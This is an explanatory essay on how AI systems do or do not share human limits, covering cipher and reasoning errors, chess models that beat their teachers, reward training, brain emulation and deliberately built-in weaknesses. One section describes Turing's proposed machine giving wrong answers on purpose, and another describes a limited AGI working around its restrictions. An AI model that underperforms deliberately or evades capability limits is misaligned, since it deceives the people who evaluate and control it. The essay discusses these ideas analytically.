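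People would also find some of these tasks easier with familiar material. Someone decoding a message can guess a word from its first few letters. But a person who can move letters back 13 places can also move them back 12, and is unlikely to produce a fluent but incorrect sentence by mistake. We could not have predicted these failures by asking what people find difficult. McCoy and colleagues compare them to the back pain people get from walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs, since in both cases something shaped for one purpose is now used for another.

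Training models to reason reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. The model formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, almost as reliably as from the first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. When the researchers made a sorting task harder, o1 again did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order.

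More recent models show related effects. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 needed more written reasoning to work out what short programs did when the programs were in an unfamiliar form, and was still less accurate. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on questions about data tables, some of which contradicted what the models had learned in training. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 58% when the tables contradicted its training, although the questions and the steps needed to answer them were the same.

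### Whether imitation stops at the human level

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a system that only imitates people can do better than the people it imitates. They trained small language models to predict the next move in Lichess games between players rated below a certain level. They didn't tell the models the rules or reward them for winning.

The models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,500 should score about 95% against one rated 1,000. Both models were therefore clearly stronger than anyone whose games they had learned from.

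They did this only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely answer. If p is the probability the model gives to a move, the usual method makes the chance of choosing that move proportional to

p^(1/T),

where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects a person to play it. As the temperature approaches zero, it nearly always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players in its training data.

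Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position. The table shows how often a model that imitates them perfectly would find it, depending on what the other 60% do.

| Temperature | Others split evenly between six bad moves | Others all choose the same bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

When a model trained on many players' games is sampled at a low temperature, it usually picks the move those players chose most often, as if they had voted. If the players make different mistakes, the votes for bad moves are divided and the best move wins, but a mistake they share becomes almost certain. A low temperature can therefore make a model better than its teachers at some things and worse at others.

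Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1, the imitator in their idealized setting can never outperform its best teacher, because its expected result is the average of its teachers' results. They also found that most of the benefit of a low temperature came from avoiding serious blunders in a small number of positions.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because stronger players' moves vary less. A player rated 1,000 plays roughly like one rated 1,500 who makes extra random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the difference between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. The weaknesses that remain at 1,500 are more likely to be things that nobody at that level understands, so a majority vote among those players can't correct them.

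Voting is only one way for a model to surpass its teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When there were 100 experts, who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

A model can also learn from the people who know a subject best if they write about it more than others do. Suppose eight people in ten share a misconception about contract law and the other two are lawyers. If each lawyer writes about it ten times and everyone else once, the text contains 20 correct statements and eight wrong ones, so most of it is right even though most of the people are mistaken. Abreu and colleagues add that a model can combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them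 could answer alone.

These effects explain how a model can know more than any person while learning only from people, but they don't remove a misconception that the best-informed writers also hold. Asking one model the same question many times doesn't help much either. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on the results of real policies, such as fines for parents who collect their children late from daycare, which made more parents late. On the harder type of question about counter-intuitive results, taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models kept making the same mistakes. GPT-5.2, however, avoided most of these mistakes, answering 94.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for GPT-4.1.

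Zhang and colleagues say that their chess models only removed errors, and that this is not evidence that the models can find solutions beyond what a human expert could devise. A model probably needs something other than imitation to find such solutions.

### What reward adds

Reinforcement learning trains a system to get more reward, whether or not it behaves like a person. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that moving from only predicting text to maximizing reward was an important step towards models like o1. In the chess example, a losing move would become less likely even if every person in the training data had played it. AlphaGo Zero, trained this way, outplayed a similar network that imitated people.

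But a system has to try a better method before reward can reinforce it. If a model imitates people so closely that it tries some method only once in a million attempts, it will need about a million attempts, on average, to discover that the method works. Training on human text helps by making sensible methods likely from the start, but it can also make unusual ones very unlikely. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that models trained this way can still go beyond what people already know, at least where a computer can check the results.

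Training with reward also corrects only the weaknesses that lower the reward. A program that fails its tests gets no reward, however plausible it looks. But when people judge the answers, a model can get reward for answers that match what they already believe, so training may strengthen a human bias. We should therefore expect biases learned from people to last longest in subjects where human opinion is the only way to score answers.

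### Copying a brain

A whole brain emulation would copy human limits much more faithfully than a language model does. It would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how to make one in their 2008 report "Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap". Researchers would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, turn the scans into a model of its cells and connections, and run the model with a simulated body. They would not need to understand how the brain produces thought.

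Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy run by emulations of human brains. They have human emotions and personalities, but a typical one thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. Employers make huge numbers of copies of the best workers. Hanson expects their minds to become less flexible with experience, so old emulations have to retire and younger copies replace them.

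An emulation would start with almost exactly the abilities and weaknesses of the person it was copied from. It would forget names and make the same errors of judgment, even on a computer with enormous memory. But its knowledge could soon become less typical of a human, because at a thousand times human speed it could complete ten years of study in less than four days. A single emulation of a well-educated adult should meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard for AGI, but it would fail Morris and colleagues' standard until it had learned far more professions than any person has.

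If a human brain can be emulated, a general AI could have nearly every human limit, and it need not have the superhuman abilities or strange gaps of present systems. This possibility is a counterexample to any claim that all general AIs must resemble chess engines, but it is not evidence of how likely developers are to build an AI with human limits.

That now looks unlikely, at least for the first AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that an emulation might need about 10^18 operations per second if a fairly simple model of neurons is enough, and 10^22 if it must reproduce their electrical activity in detail. The largest supercomputers already reach the lower figure, so getting the data may be the bigger problem. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), researchers need to map a brain's structure and record its activity. They also need to know molecular details that determine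 how strong its connections are and how easily its neurons fire.

Researchers have mapped the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2018) called simulating a human brain infeasible at the time and proposed starting with insect brains, which it said might be achievable within 20 years. General models have advanced much faster than brain emulation. They may eventually make emulation easier by speeding up neuroscience, but models that could do most of that research might well already count as AGI.

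### Mistakes on purpose

Developers could also give a machine human weaknesses deliberately. Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge might identify the machine because it is too good at arithmetic, so Turing suggested that it could make deliberate mistakes. In one of his imagined conversations, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721.

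Turing's machine could add numbers perfectly for its own purposes and still give the judge a wrong answer. A test that records only answers can't distinguish this machine from one that is bad at arithmetic, so a human-like pattern of strengths and weaknesses doesn't prove that a machine has human limits.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes limiting what an AGI can actually do by restricting its computing power and memory, and perhaps giving it some human biases, so that its abilities do not exceed ours by several orders of magnitude. Yampolskiy mentions some of the human limits that this research studies, such as many people's inability to multiply 13 by 17, remember the name of someone they have just met, or say what they had for breakfast last Tuesday. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) summarizes the goal as an AGI that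 is no more capable than an average person but still general.

Giving an AI human weaknesses could reduce some dangers. A machine with too little memory to hold a power station's plans can't use them to work out how to sabotage it. But a general system can often get round a limit on a single ability. If it is bad at arithmetic but can program, it can write a calculator. Developers would also have to restrict its tools and its ability to copy itself, since a thousand machines of average human ability could do far more than one average person. Human biases might make an AGI more dangerous, since an overconfident machine, for example, is less likely to ask for help when it needs it.

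The chess program Stockfish has weaker settings that give people a chance of winning, and Zhang and colleagues rated its lowest level on Lichess at about 1,550. But reducing a program's strength doesn't make it play like a person of that strength. To create a more human opponent, researchers built Maia, a set of networks that learned to imitate players at particular ratings. It seems easier to produce human-like weaknesses by training a program on human play than by weakening it afterwards.

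Most customers would prefer an accounting program that doesn't make mistakes, so companies have little commercial reason to limit a general AI in this way unless the law requires it. They have more reason when the weakness is part of the product. For example, a simulated patient for medical students should sometimes forget which pills it takes.
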